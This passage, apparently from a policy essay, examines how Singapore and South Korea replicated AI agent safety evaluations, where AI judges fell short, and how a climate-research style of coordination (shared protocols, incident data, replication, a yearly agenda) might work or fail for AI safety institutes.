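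Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, but the numbers are somewhat more encouraging. Five of the six pairs differ by less than five percentage points. The exception is model B on Singapore's scenarios, with a gap of 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, chance would typically produce a gap of about 9 points, so the software probably explains much of the difference.

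Nearly all of that gap comes from correctness. Model B met every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of South Korea's. But it had the highest share of fully correct runs in Singapore's version and the lowest in South Korea's. A company that saw only one set of results could have chosen the wrong model for its office work.

The institutes were right to score safety separately from task completion. In Singapore's runs of a task about a delayed delivery, models A and C did everything the task required but never met all the safety criteria. An agent can also look safe because it failed at the task, since it cannot leak anything in an email it never sends. The institutes therefore counted how often a safety question did not apply. For model C on South Korea's scenarios, that happened 2.5% of the time in Singapore's runs and 19% in South Korea's.

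The main weakness is that both institutes used the same model as judge. If that model missed a certain kind of leak, it would have missed it in both sets of results, much as shared code can give several climate models the same error. In the third joint test, two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Using different judges, or having people mark a sample, would have made the agreement between Singapore and South Korea stronger evidence.

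### The version most likely to work

The WCRP has done best with narrow questions, common standards and work that countries could divide among themselves. Something similar for AI could start with four tasks:

| Task | What exists in 2026 | What coordination could add |
|---|---|---|
| Common protocols | The network's first guide to good practice | A small set of tests that every institute runs itself |
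| Incident data | Public trackers with hundreds of reports | A standard form, and a confidential way to report |
| Replication | The work of Singapore and South Korea | A second institute to repeat each important test |
| Research agenda | A new Singapore Consensus after 13 months | A short yearly list from which topics drop out unless members renew them |

Replication need not take many evaluations. If ten institutes each designed one test and ran all ten, they would run 100 evaluations in total. If each ran its own test and repeated one other, they would need only 20, and a second institute would still check every result.

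Incident data would help evaluators check whether their tests predict real failures. Existing trackers probably capture only a small part of what goes wrong. A standard report should include how widely people use the system, because a simple count can mislead. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third.

The yearly agenda would need a firm rule for removing topics. The WCRP has found it much easier to add priorities than to drop them, and the Singapore Consensus has already grown from three research areas to four. A fixed end date worked for the WCRP's tropical ocean programme. For an AI safety topic, a year is probably long enough because the field changes so fast.

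None of this requires a new organisation. The network could run the protocols and replication, and the Singapore meeting could set the agenda. A new body above them might only give them one more partner to deal with, as the Earth System Science Partnership did for the research programmes it linked.

### How it could fail

Common protocols are useful only if the tests measure something real. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what happens outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and she called tests on several interacting systems "a mess."

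If ten institutes adopt the same weak test, their matching results may look like ten independent confirmations. Companies would train their models to pass the test and might cite a good score as a reason to release them. CMIP's critics make a similar complaint about climate research, but climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of measurements. AI evaluators have no comparable record, so they have more reason to keep several competing methods. The institutes could reduce the risk by spending a fixed share of their time on tests outside the common set.

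The leading institutes could also impose their own definition of harm. In the third joint test, AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. They cannot show that this lack of control caused the errors, but it would have made the errors harder to correct.

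Another objection is that a lack of research may not be the main problem. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A research agenda cannot provide those incentives, and a long debate about priorities could give developers an excuse to wait. Replicated tests might put some pressure on developers, but only if the institutes publish the models' names.
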